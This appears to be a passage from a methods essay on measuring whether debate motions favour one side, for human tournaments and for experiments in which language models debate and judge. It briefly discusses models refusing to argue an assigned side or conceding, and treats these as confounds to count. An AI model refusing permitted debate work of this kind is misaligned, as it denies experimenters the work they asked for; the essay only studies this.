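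Part of the disagreement comes from how vetoes work. A team has a few minutes to decide, and it compares the motion with only two others. If two of the three are terrible for PRO, PRO teams may mostly veto the worse one, so the other gets few PRO vetoes. Vetoes also determine which rooms debate the motion. The teams that argue the harder side chose not to veto the motion, perhaps because they had a good case, so the win record may understate the imbalance.

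The most lopsided motions may be debated too rarely for win counts to be useful. At the Australasian championship, CON teams vetoed a motion welcoming China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank 35 times and PRO teams vetoed it 13 times, so only one of 39 rooms debated it. One result can't show whether the motion was balanced, but the vetoes are a strong sign that the teams expected CON to struggle.

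Vetoes give some indication of which side a motion favours. The Australasian page, the page with the ghost kitchens and *Motion Statistics*, from a more recent tournament, record both vetoes and wins. Between them, they list 28 preliminary-round motions that at least ten rooms debated and that one side won more often. On 22 of the 28, the side that vetoed the motion more often also lost more often. If vetoes were unrelated to wins, a match on at least 22 motions would occur only about once in 500 times.

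So debaters can often tell in advance which side will have the harder time, which gives some support to Li's idea of asking them which side they would pick. They are much less reliable at judging how much harder it will be, as the urban planning motion shows. For a research team that can't run hundreds of debates per motion, asking debaters is a reasonable first filter.

### Li's tests for four-team debates

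Judges rank the four teams in a British Parliamentary debate and award them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst, so counting PRO and CON wins would discard much of the result. Li has proposed two tests for these debates.

In his original test, a motion is fair if each of the four positions has an equal chance of coming first. The test compares each position's share of first places with a quarter. The further the shares are from a quarter, the larger the test statistic. In a large tournament, a fair motion gives a value above 7.815 only 5% of the time. Suppose there are 20 rooms, and opening government comes first in 2, opening opposition in 5, closing government in 4 and closing opposition in 9. The statistic is about 5.1, so the motion passes even though the results look bad for opening government.

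Li replaced this test within weeks, in *A better fairness test* (2012), because it ignores every result except first place and can reject a motion merely because one position's results vary less than the others'. Suppose opening government always finishes second or third, each half the time. It earns an average of 1.5 points, a quarter of the six available, but never comes first. With enough rooms, the original test would reject the motion as unfair. Debaters already believed that opening government's results vary less than other teams', so the test could have rejected motions because of a feature of the format.

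The replacement calls a motion fair if teams in every position can expect 1.5 points. It uses the average points of opening government, opening opposition and closing government. Closing opposition's average adds no information, because the four must add up to six. With *N* rooms, the statistic is:

z = *N* × (averages − 1.5)ᵀ V⁻¹ (averages − 1.5)

Here "averages" is the list of three averages, and V is a matrix showing how much the three teams' points vary between rooms and how they vary together. The formula measures how far the averages are from 1.5, giving less weight to differences that ordinary variation between rooms could explain. The threshold is again 7.815.

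Li tried it in *Motion Fairness Analysis for Huber Debates 2012* (2012) on six motions that 80 teams debated in 20 rooms. The p-value in the last column is the chance of results at least this uneven if the motion is fair.

| Motion | Opening government | Opening opposition | Closing government | Closing opposition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban employers from seeing criminal records | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.73 |
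| Politicians should not glorify military service | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Cap the working week at 40 hours | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| Juries should not convict criminals who act in the public interest | 0.75 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 2.35 | 0.00000001 |
| Defriend people who post offensive political views | 0.80 | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.00003 |
| New democracies should ban religious parties | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.95 | 0.18 |

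Two of the six motions fail the test. On the jury motion, both government teams did badly, as one would expect if the motion favoured CON. On the Facebook friends motion, opening government did very badly but closing government did better than average. This suggests that the debate was hard to open rather than that the motion was hard to defend, and the imbalance might not occur in a debate with one team on each side.

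Li's commentary puts the odds of the jury result at 1 in 10 billion, while the p-value he prints is about 1 in 80 million. Both figures are far too extreme for 20 rooms, because the test has to estimate the variation between rooms from the same few results. Hotelling's version of the test allows for this and gives odds of roughly 1 in 5,000, which is still more than enough to reject the motion.

Li also asks whether better teams reliably beat worse ones on a motion, or whether it is fair only "in the sense that a dice is fair". These tests cannot distinguish the two cases, because a motion decided by chance, such as "Heads is a better call than tails", would pass all of them.

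### False alarms and missed imbalances

Li gives several warnings about his tests, and most of them also apply to Tabbycat's. The mathematics assumes a large number of debates, and he would hesitate to use his tests at a tournament with fewer than 20 rooms.

A test at the 5% level will also reject one fair motion in 20. At a tournament with six fair motions, it has about a 26% chance of rejecting at least one. Testing one motion several times, for instance on different groups of rooms, raises the risk of a false alarm in the same way. Li advises a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, each would have to reach 1% rather than 5%.

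More motions will fail the chi-squared test at larger tournaments, even if the setters are just as good. If PRO wins 9 of 15 debates, chi-squared is 0.6, and the motion easily passes at the 5% level. If PRO wins 90 of 150, the win rate is the same but chi-squared is 6, and the motion fails. The number of failed motions is therefore a poor way to compare tournaments.

How many debates does it take to detect an imbalance? Suppose PRO's true chance of winning is 60%, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of rejecting fairness at the 5% level. The usual formula is:

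*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

The 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single result if the motion is fair, and the square root is the standard deviation if PRO's chance of winning is 60%. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the imbalance, at 80%. Detecting a smaller imbalance takes far more debates because the gap is squared.

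| PRO's true win rate | Side advantage | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 783 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 194 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 47 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 20 |
| 88% | 2.00 | 11 |

Few tournaments hold close to 194 debates on one motion. With 15 debates, a test at the 5% level detects an imbalance only if one side wins at least 12. If PRO has a 60% chance of winning each debate, the test has about a 9% chance of detecting the imbalance.

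Mismatched opponents make a side advantage harder to detect. If a motion has a side advantage of 0.5, PRO wins 62% of debates between equals. But if one debater in every pair is better by 2 and argues PRO half the time, PRO's win rate falls to 55%, because skill decides most of the debates. Detecting the advantage then takes about 690 debates instead of about 130. Tournaments reduce this problem by pairing teams with similar records in later rounds, and experimenters can reduce it by having a model debate itself.

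Language models can easily hold 194 debates on a motion, but the formula assumes that the debates are independent. At a tournament, different people argue in every room, whereas two copies of one model, with the same prompts and the same judge, may keep producing much the same debate, so that later runs add little. Even 194 varied debates would show only how balanced the motion is for that model and that judge. Under the world championship's manual, a motion should be balanced at every skill level, but a record that pools many debaters can look even when the motion favours PRO among weak debaters and CON among strong ones.

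### Why passing the test doesn't establish balance

According to Tabbycat's documentation, a pass means only that there isn't enough evidence to call the motion unbalanced. The label "probably balanced" is a stronger claim. The program gives it to a motion about whether businesses should take public positions on social issues, which PRO won 7 times and CON 8 times. The record is nearly even, but the 95% confidence interval for PRO's win rate runs from about 21% to 73%, or a side advantage from −1.3 to 1.0.

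To show that a motion is balanced, an experimenter should choose a tolerable range in advance, say a PRO win rate between 40% and 60%, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the win rate lies inside it. If 100 debates split exactly 50–50, the 95% interval is almost exactly 40% to 60%. Debates on a perfectly balanced motion seldom split that evenly, so the motion needs a little over 200 debates to have an 80% chance of passing, even with the narrower 90% interval that statisticians usually use for this purpose.

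The Huber results suggest that an unbalanced motion can pass, because the four motions that passed look less fair together than any of them looks alone. Opening government averaged less than 1.5 points on each of the six motions, and 1.25 points over the 80 debates on the four that passed. If its true average on those four were 1.5, a result that far off would occur about 3% of the time. This calculation is rough because the same teams spoke in several rounds.

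Li read the same results more hopefully. Some motions were statistically indistinguishable from fair, so he suggested that choosing motions carefully could fix most of the alleged unfairness between positions in this format.

A study *comparing experienced judges and lay judges* gives a reason for doubt. At the 2014 HWS Round Robin, an invitational tournament for 16 of the world's best teams, one panel of experienced judges and at least one panel of people new to competitive debating separately ranked the teams in each of the 20 preliminary debates. Closing opposition tended to do better and opening government worse with both kinds of judge. The pattern was similar in the tournament's results over seven years and at the 2014 world championship, so a particular motion probably isn't the cause. The effect was stronger with the inexperienced judges. The researchers suggest it comes from how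 the positions relate to an audience, rather than from habits debaters have taught each other.

Part of a motion's apparent side advantage may therefore come from the format or the judge. Comparing the motion with others helps separate these causes. If PRO wins 45% of debates on one motion and 45% on all the others, replacing that motion is unlikely to help. PRO is still at a disadvantage, though, so anyone comparing two debaters on that motion has to allow for the full five-point difference from 50%.

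### Larger studies of debate records

Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer have collected data that could be used for this comparison. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, they built a large open dataset of US college debates and analysed twelve years of Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-against-one format, testing for an overall side bias and for biases on particular topics. Debaters in this league argue the same resolution for a whole season, so each topic has a far longer record than a motion that one tournament uses for an hour. An overall bias would suggest that the format or the judging is the cause, while a bias that changes with the topic would suggest that the resolutions are.

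Kobayashi (2022), in *Exploring the Impartialities of Debate Motions in High School Parliamentary Debate Tournaments*, looks instead at what lopsided motions have in common, using 540 results on 24 motions from six tournaments in Japan. Kobayashi examined the motions with a large gap between the two sides' win rates and identified four traits that partly explain why PRO found them hard to win. The analysis also led to five recommendations for choosing motions.

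That is an average of 22 or 23 debates per motion. With 22 debates, a chi-squared test at the 5% level would detect a true 60–40 split only about 16% of the time, so a study of this size will mostly find severe imbalances. Even if all 24 motions were fair, it would be normal for the test to reject one or two by chance, and a careful reader could probably find a plausible explanation for those too. It is therefore best to treat the four traits as predictions and check them on new motions, ideally by having someone mark the motions that have them before any debates take place.

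## Why can a motion be lopsided for language models?

When models debate, positions that the debaters or the judge already hold can give one side an advantage, as can the cases and the format.

People have positions too, but a tournament limits the effect of any one person's. Teams draw for sides, dozens of them debate the same motion, and each room has its own judges. A judge who wants to abolish the penny might decide one debate in twenty. In an AI experiment, one model may write every speech for both sides while another judges every debate. If that judge wants to abolish the penny, CON benefits every time. So a motion that passes the chi-squared test at a tournament can still be lopsided for a particular set of models.

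It helps to split the side advantage into three parts:

side advantage = difference between the cases + debaters' lean + judge's lean

The debaters' lean is how much PRO gains if the models argue better for it because they agree with it. The judge's lean is how much PRO gains if the judge agreed with it before the debate. Either lean is negative if it helps CON. Suppose the cases are equally strong, and the debaters and the judge each lean towards PRO by 0.7. The side advantage is then 1.4, and PRO wins 80% of debates between equally skilled debaters. If the judge leaned towards CON by 0.7 instead, the leans would cancel and PRO would win half. An experimenter can't count on the leans cancelling, because models trained on similar text may well lean the same way.

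### Do models argue worse against their own views?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to take a clear position on 300 questions, most of them short moral scenarios. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its prior stance. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

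Each pair of models debated each question four times, twice taking turns and twice writing each round's speeches simultaneously. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged every debate. To measure the effect of belief, the researchers treated each model as two debaters, one arguing for its prior stance and one against it, and gave each a separate Elo rating. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior stance.

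This doesn't show that belief made the models argue better. One scenario is about whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If all four models say no, then whichever model argues against lying is defending its own belief, but it also has a much easier case to make. The gap in ratings would appear even if belief had no effect on the speeches. The four models seem to have agreed about most of the scenarios, because the researchers could sort the scenarios by the moral rule that the models put first.

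Questions the models disagree on would make a better test. Suppose model A wants to keep the penny and model B wants to abolish it, and each debates a third model from both sides. If the only effect is that CON has the easier case, both models should do better as CON. If belief matters too, B should gain more than A from switching to CON. The published ratings combine all the questions, so they can't separate these effects.

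The debaters' instructions also complicate the results. They described the judge as someone whose views conflicted with the model's prior stance, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice, but the real judge had no such personality. A debater arguing for revenge may have tailored its case to the imaginary judge and put off the real one, which would lower its rating for a reason unrelated to what the model believes.

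The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that the same model had made for and against its prior stance on a question. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the prior stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though the models won less often with those arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, whose lies are often longer and more elaborate than the truth, but they doubt that it carries over to AI. Alternatively, the models may have argued both sides about equally well, and the judge may have preferred one of the conclusions.

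*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. In it, five models wrote answers of up to 100 words for each side of questions that divide people, and a copy of the same model then scored each answer out of 10. The two sides' scores differed by an average of only 1.13 points. A model's scores for its own writing are weak evidence, but a large handicap in arguing the other side should have produced a larger gap.

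### Refusals and concessions

A model's views affect the result most obviously when it refuses to argue its assigned side. Suppose a motion is balanced whenever both models argue, but the model assigned PRO refuses in 30% of debates and the model assigned CON never does. If every refusal counts as a loss, PRO wins only 35% of the debates, a side advantage of about −0.6. Refusals that are equally common on both sides don't favour either side, but they make the results less informative about skill.

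Conceding is a milder version of the same problem. Khan and colleagues found a "self-defeating bias" in their debaters, which often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer to a question about a story. Those debaters had access to the story, which showed that the answer was wrong. A contested motion comes with no such text, but a model that strongly favors one side might still concede more often when arguing for the other.

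Carro and colleagues told the debaters not to concede. Radharapu and colleagues added a critic, a second copy of the model that suggests improvements to each speech, and told the debater to rewrite anything that conceded the point. This probably makes the sides more even, but the experiment then tests the debater and critic together.

Counting how often a model refuses to give an opinion is a poor substitute for counting refusals in debates. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLM-Bias-Bench and tests 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, ranging from abortion and a wealth tax to the shape of the Earth. Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who talks to the model for five turns and who supports the claim, opposes it or is undecided. In half of the conversations the user asks for the model's opinion with growing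 insistence, and in the other half the user discusses the topic without asking. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, classifies the final reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the conversations in which the user asked for its opinion. When the user argued instead, refusals fell to 1% or less. The lower rate is encouraging for debate experiments, but the models in these conversations could take any position. A model told to defend one side of a motion on abortion could refuse more often.

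### The judge's own position

In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, the judge read 12 debates on each question twice, with the speeches in a different order the second time. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question went to the same side. Random verdicts would have given about 60%, since one side usually gets a few more wins by luck. A win rate of 84.5% corresponds to a side advantage of about 1.7. Skill still mattered, because o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash when both models argued both sides.

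The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role in its repeatedly choosing the same side. But they didn't record those beliefs, and an impartial judge would also keep choosing the same side if that side had the stronger case. That seems the more likely explanation for a question such as whether to lie about one's qualifications.

Radharapu and colleagues studied judges more directly, using questions chosen because people disagree about them. They collected ten datasets of 43 to 100 questions each, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% gave the same answer.

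They tested each model in three roles. As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or say that the question was debatable. As a judge, it compared two short answers, one for each side, and could call a tie. In a variant of this role, it scored each answer separately. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy read the transcript in both orders and named a winner or called a tie. The table gives the percentage of neutral results on 100 topics from ProCon.org, which also supplied some of Salvi and colleagues' topics.

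| Model | Neutral as answerer | Ties between short answers | Ties after debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 38% |

A model that calls nearly every one of these topics debatable will usually still pick a winner when it judges debates on them. Picking a winner is a judge's job, so this isn't bias in itself. A judge that never called a tie but chose PRO in half the debates on a motion would be ideal. A judge that kept choosing PRO whatever the debaters wrote would be a problem, but counting ties can't reveal it.

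In the researchers' examples, the judges tended to default to "no" in scientific disputes with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections. On citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent. A judge that defaults to "no" would favour CON on "Cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections" and PRO on "Cranberry juice does not help prevent urinary infections". A setter could try both wordings to see whether the advantage switches sides.

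In a further test, the researchers had each of the five models judge debates between copies of the others. The proportion of ties depended on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. The researchers conclude that a judge's stance is probably inherent and doesn't depend on how persuasive the transcripts are. The tie rates don't establish this, because two judges could each call 20% of debates ties and disagree about who won all the rest.

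### When debaters and judge lean the same way

When copies of one model play both debaters and the judge, as in Radharapu and colleagues' main debates, they very likely lean toward the same side. One debater then argues for its own view, the other argues against its own, and the judge agrees with the first.

Choosing a judge from another developer may not remove the bias, because that judge can share the debaters' leaning. When the simulated user in LLM-Bias-Bench asked for an opinion, seven of the nine large models opposed an amnesty for former president Jair Bolsonaro over the January 2023 attacks in Brasília, and none supported it. Seven of the nine supported same-sex marriage. The models disagreed on other topics, such as a strict cap on government spending, which Grok 4.2 favoured and Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 opposed. With those models, the spending motion looks safer than the other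 two, because an experimenter can at least find a judge with the opposite view and see whether the results change.

However, a model may change its stated opinion when a user argues with it. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often a model ended up agreeing with the user whichever side of a claim the user took. The median model did so on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. When the user argued, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 8% of topics and Kimi K2 on 24%. Even when a model had taken a side in conversation with an undecided user, Claude Opus 4.6 could persuade it to take the opposite side in 71% of 200 cases.

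A judge's prior stance may still matter in a debate, even though a few paragraphs of argument can change it. The user in those conversations argued for one side over five turns, and nobody argued back. A debate judge reads a case for each side, so the pressure to agree with one may largely cancel the pressure to agree with the other. Measuring how much of the prior stance is left at the end requires running debates.

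The organiser of a hobbyist tournament with 14 models and 273 debates found that models struggled to win when arguing against the consensus. Weak cases, reluctant debaters or a judge who shared the consensus would each produce that result. The finding is a good reason to check such motions, but it provides little evidence about which of these causes is responsible.

### What changes with human judges

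*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and people. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it independently without being told who the debaters were. Each rater named a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities, such as clarity and use of evidence. The model came sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Its win rate was 51.2%, which can't come from counting 100 whole debates, so it presumably counts each rater's verdict separately, as 256 wins out of 500.

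That figure combines PRO and CON debates, so it can't show whether the motions were balanced. It would be the same if the model argued each side equally often and won 80% of its debates as PRO and about 22% as CON.

The raters also gave their own position on the motion before and after the debate. They tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. This could be because good speeches both won debates and changed minds, but it could also reflect bias, since a rater who already favoured PRO could name PRO the winner and then favour it a little more. Checking for bias would require comparing the raters' positions before the debate with their verdicts.

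Raters can be biased without making a motion lopsided, as long as their biases cancel. Suppose raters who favour PRO beforehand give it the win 70% of the time, and raters who oppose it do so 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, PRO gets half the verdicts. If 80% of the raters favour PRO, it gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. Surveys like the one by Salvi and colleagues can therefore help in choosing motions for a large human panel, whose leanings are more likely to cancel if opinion is evenly divided. They don't serve this purpose with a model judge.

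A small group of raters may not be evenly split on a motion. Wang and colleagues had three people vote on each debate, and their audience often seemed to vote by its own beliefs. If two of the three supported the motion and one opposed it, that would tilt the result.

### How to check a motion

A prior stance in the debaters or the judge is the easiest thing to check for. The experimenter should ask each model about the motion several times, in different wordings, before mentioning a debate, as Carro and colleagues did with their debaters. Asking which side a model would rather defend in front of a particular judge doesn't work. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the model, the model frequently chose the side the judge favored.

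A model's answer also depends on the options it is given. On a dataset of questions with conflicting evidence online, GPT-4o gave a neutral answer 85% of the time when Radharapu and colleagues offered it that option, and 31% of the time when they didn't. Each question is therefore worth asking both with and without a neutral option. The answer can also change between runs. When Nogueira and colleagues reran 148 of their conversations with the same settings, the model's final position matched in only 79% of them.

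Recording the judge's stance is less common. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) does this with human judges, comparing the accuracy of those with mainstream and sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy can't be measured on a contested motion, but recording their stances would still show whether judges with different views pick different winners.

The next step is to have a model debate itself on the motion many times, to estimate the total side advantage for that model and judge, including any effect of speaking last. Moniri and colleagues ran two self-debates per topic for each model, which is enough to suggest an imbalance but too few to measure it. Running hundreds to screen a motion before using it would extend their method.

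To isolate the judge's lean, the experimenter can give the same transcripts to judges from several model families. The speeches don't change, so any systematic difference in the verdicts must come from the judges. Suppose one judge gives PRO 20 wins in 100 debates on the penny motion, and another gives it 45. If the two disagree about 35 debates, then the second judge alone chose PRO in 30 of them and the first judge alone chose PRO in 5. If neither judge favoured PRO more than the other, those 35 disagreements should split about evenly. The chi-squared formula for wins works here too, and (30 − 5)² / 35 is 17.9, far above the 6.635 needed at the 1% level. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

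Nogueira and colleagues tested part of this by giving four judge models 300 conversations. Pairs of judges agreed on 78% to 90% of them, and all four agreed on 70%. The judges were deciding which position a model had taken, and they may disagree more about who won a debate. Radharapu and colleagues swapped judges in real debates but compared how often they called ties. A comparison of how often each judge chooses PRO is still needed.

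If every judge favours CON, CON may have the stronger case, the debaters may lean towards CON, or the judges may all share that lean. Repeating the debates with a model that leans towards PRO would help to show whether the debaters' lean is the cause. A panel of people with evenly divided views could then judge a sample of the transcripts. If CON keeps winning with different debaters and with that panel, it probably has the better case, and changing the judge won't make the motion balanced.

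The experimenter should count refusals and concessions separately for PRO and CON, and calculate the win rate with and without the debates that contain them. No experiment described here reports that comparison for contested motions, but making it requires no extra debates. If PRO wins 35% of all debates but 50% of those in which both sides argued, rewriting the instructions may help more than replacing the motion.

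## Does swapping sides make up for an unbalanced motion?

If a motion favours CON, an experimenter can keep it and have the two models debate it twice, swapping sides for the second debate. The motion then gives neither model an overall advantage, but the two debates reveal less about the models' skill than two debates on a balanced motion would, and other kinds of unfairness can remain.

### What the swap cancels

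Let *d* be model A's skill minus model B's, and let *s* be the motion's side advantage. In the log-odds model of who wins:

log-odds that A wins as PRO = *d* + *s*

log-odds that A wins as CON = *d* − *s*

The average of the two is *d*, however lopsided the motion is. Half the difference between them is *s*, so the same debates also measure the motion's imbalance.

Suppose A wins 92 of 100 debates as PRO and 18 of 100 as CON. A's log-odds of winning are ln(92/8), or 2.44, as PRO and ln(18/82), or −1.52, as CON. Their average, 0.46, estimates the skill gap, and half their difference, 1.98, estimates the side advantage. A true skill gap of 0.5 and a true side advantage of 2 would produce almost exactly these results.

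Researchers often average the win rates instead, which gives 55% here. That is enough to identify A as the better model, but on a balanced motion, a 55% win rate would mean a skill gap of only 0.2, less than half the true one. Averaging can shrink the gaps between Elo ratings in the same way. Carro and colleagues averaged the verdicts over both assignments of sides before they fitted Elo ratings. Their judge chose the same side of a question so often that the ratings probably understate the differences between the models.

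Even when models swap sides, an unbalanced motion pulls their win rates toward 50%. This does little harm if every pair of models debates the same motions. If they don't, comparing win rates between pairs can be misleading. A model that is better than its opponent by 0.5 in log-odds wins 62% of its debates on balanced motions, while a model that is better by 1 wins only 52% of its side-swapped debates on motions with a side advantage of 4.

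The next table assumes one model is better by 0.5. A sweep is a pair in which one model wins both debates. The last column compares how many debates are needed to estimate the skill gap with the same precision.

| Side advantage | Wins as PRO | Wins as CON | Average | Pairs that end in a sweep | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 53% | 1× |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 23% | 2.1× |
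| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 4% | 12× |

The last column comes from *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much information a debate gives about the skill gap. On a balanced motion each debate contributes 0.235, so a pair contributes 0.470. At a side advantage of 2, the two debates contribute 0.070 and 0.149, or 0.219 together, so the experimenter needs 0.470/0.219, or about 2.1, times as many debates as on a balanced motion. This assumes the experimenter already knows the side advantage. An experimenter who has to estimate it from the same debates, or who only counts wins, needs about 2.5 times as many debates at a side advantage of 2 and 15 times as many at 4.

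The sweeps show where the information goes. The odds that a sweep is A's rather than B's are A's odds in the two debates multiplied together:

e^(*d* + *s*) × e^(*d* − *s*) = e^(2*d*)

Swapping sides cancels the side advantage when you compare how often each model sweeps a pair, meaning it wins from both sides. With a skill gap of 0.5, A sweeps about 2.7 pairs for every one that B sweeps, however lopsided the motion. But on a lopsided motion, the same side wins both debates in most pairs, so each model gets one win and the pair gives no evidence of which is better. Even on Moniri and colleagues' list of 25 topics, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 split 10 pairs this way.

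Swapping sides removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information. Running twice as many debates may be worthwhile to keep an interesting motion with a side advantage of 2. When the advantage is 4, finding another motion nearly always takes less effort than running the extra debates.

### What survives the swap

The derivation assumes that each model is equally good on both sides. Suppose A's log-odds of beating B are generally 0.5, but A hedges whenever it has to defend medical aid in dying, which lowers them by 2. If the motion is otherwise balanced, A's log-odds are −1.5 as PRO and 0.5 as CON, so it wins 18% of its debates as PRO and 62% as CON. Its average is 40%, which makes it look like the worse debater.

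Further debates between A and B on this motion can't reveal the cause, because the win rates would be exactly the same if the motion favoured CON by 1 and A were worse than B by 0.5 on both sides. If other models win about equally often as PRO and CON when they debate copies of themselves, the weakness is probably A's. Whether it should count against A depends on the purpose of the ranking. A model that can't defend one side of a public controversy is arguably a worse debater, but a single motion shouldn't determine its rank.

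Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, rated each debater separately for defending correct and incorrect answers, as did Khan and colleagues. With contested motions, the two ratings could be for arguing PRO and arguing CON. This would reveal a model that defends proposals badly in general, but not a weakness on one motion, because each rating averages across motions.

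Swapping also doesn't remove an advantage that a model has on both sides. If the judge likes A's style, A benefits in both debates, and the average log-odds include all of that benefit. Kenton and colleagues noticed that two judges from Google's Gemini family gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest. They speculate that judges prefer writing by models from their own family. A judge from a family with no model in the debate avoids this particular problem.

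A judge's lean towards one side of the motion is part of *s*, so it cancels when the models swap sides. But a judge who always chooses CON gives each model one win per pair of debates, so the best debater ties with the worst. A panel of judges who all chose this way would produce the same tie, so adding judges helps only if some of them are open to PRO's case.

### When PRO always opens

In many formats PRO speaks first and CON has the last word. Let *c* be the advantage of speaking last. Then:

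log-odds that A wins as PRO = *d* + *s* − *c*

log-odds that A wins as CON = *d* − *s* + *c*

The average is still *d*, so the comparison between the models remains fair. But half the difference is now *s* − *c*, which combines the effect of the motion with that of the format. If the last word is worth 0.5 to CON, a motion that favours PRO by 0.5 will look balanced, and a motion with equally strong cases will seem to favour CON. Neither result would hold in a format where PRO speaks last.

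A worse mistake is to tie the speaking order to the model, for example by using a script that calls model A first in every debate and changes only the side it argues. A's log-odds are then *d* + *s* − *c* and *d* − *s* − *c*, which average to *d* − *c*. Swapping sides cancels *s* but leaves *c*, so the comparison is unfair to A.

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, found a pattern that could come from speaking order in debates from debate.org, where users debated in writing and other users voted. They selected debates of three to five rounds in which one side won the vote on who made the more convincing arguments by more than two votes.

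| Rounds | Debates CON won | Debates in which CON spoke last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 55.1% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 62.1% | 78.1% |

The researchers think CON probably won more often because it usually spoke last. They also report that always picking the closing side as the winner is right in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. If either side had that chance of winning when it closed, CON would win 0.78 × 67.5% + 0.22 × 32.5%, or about 60%. Speaking order could therefore account for most of CON's lead, though it doesn't explain why the lead was so much smaller in four-round debates.

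Even so, these records don't show that the last word persuaded voters. In the paper's example debate, the first speaker thanks whoever accepts the challenge and then begins to argue. The second speaker could apparently read the opening before deciding whether to accept, and people would tend to accept debates they expected to win.

Liu, Liu and He tested model judges on 1,300 debates chosen to separate the effect of speaking order from that of side. PRO and CON closed equally often, and the closing side had won exactly half the time. GPT-3.5 gave PRO the win in 61% of debates when PRO spoke last and 33% when CON did. Half the difference in log-odds, about 0.56, estimates *c* for that judge. GPT-4 gave PRO 55% and 45%, so its *c* was only about 0.2.

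As judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to choose whichever side the final question in their instructions listed second. When PRO was labeled "1" and CON "−1", GPT-3.5 usually chose CON, even when PRO spoke last. Experimenters therefore need to vary the labels and the order of the options as well as the order of the speeches. Both models are now old, and the researchers warn that later models may not share these biases.

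### Evidence with newer judges

Kenton and colleagues compared two debate formats. In sequential debates, the second debater reads the first debater's speech before replying, while in simultaneous debates, both write each round's speeches without seeing the other's. The researchers found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy and concluded that the extra reply is unimportant.

However, accuracy is a poor test of this. They randomised whether the correct answer came first or second, so a judge who favours the last speaker gains accuracy in some debates and loses it in others. Suppose the correct side has an advantage of 1 in log-odds and speaking last is worth 0.5 to either side. The judge is right 82% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 62% when it speaks first, or 72% on average. With no order effect, the figure would be 73%. An order effect large enough to distort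 a ranking could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of accuracy.

Carro and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge 290 sequential debates between each pair of models and counted the wins. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. But the first debater had often chosen its side to suit the imaginary judge described in its instructions, so the second may have had the easier case. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the advantage came from speaking second.

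A newer experiment with people points in the opposite direction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The researchers say their design lets them estimate position effects without confounding.

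That claim is too strong, because there were only four stories and the speaking order was fixed in each. Among the two-thirds of participants who explained their choice in writing, the first speaker won about 72%, 66%, 71% and 49% of the verdicts in the four stories. The first speaker may have had the better case in three of them. Six language models also judged the four debates in which neither side used the rhetorical tricks under study. They were right 5 times out of 12 when the true accusation came first and 8 times out of 12 when it came second. These 24 verdicts are far too few to establish a difference, but they do not support a first-speaker advantage with model judges.

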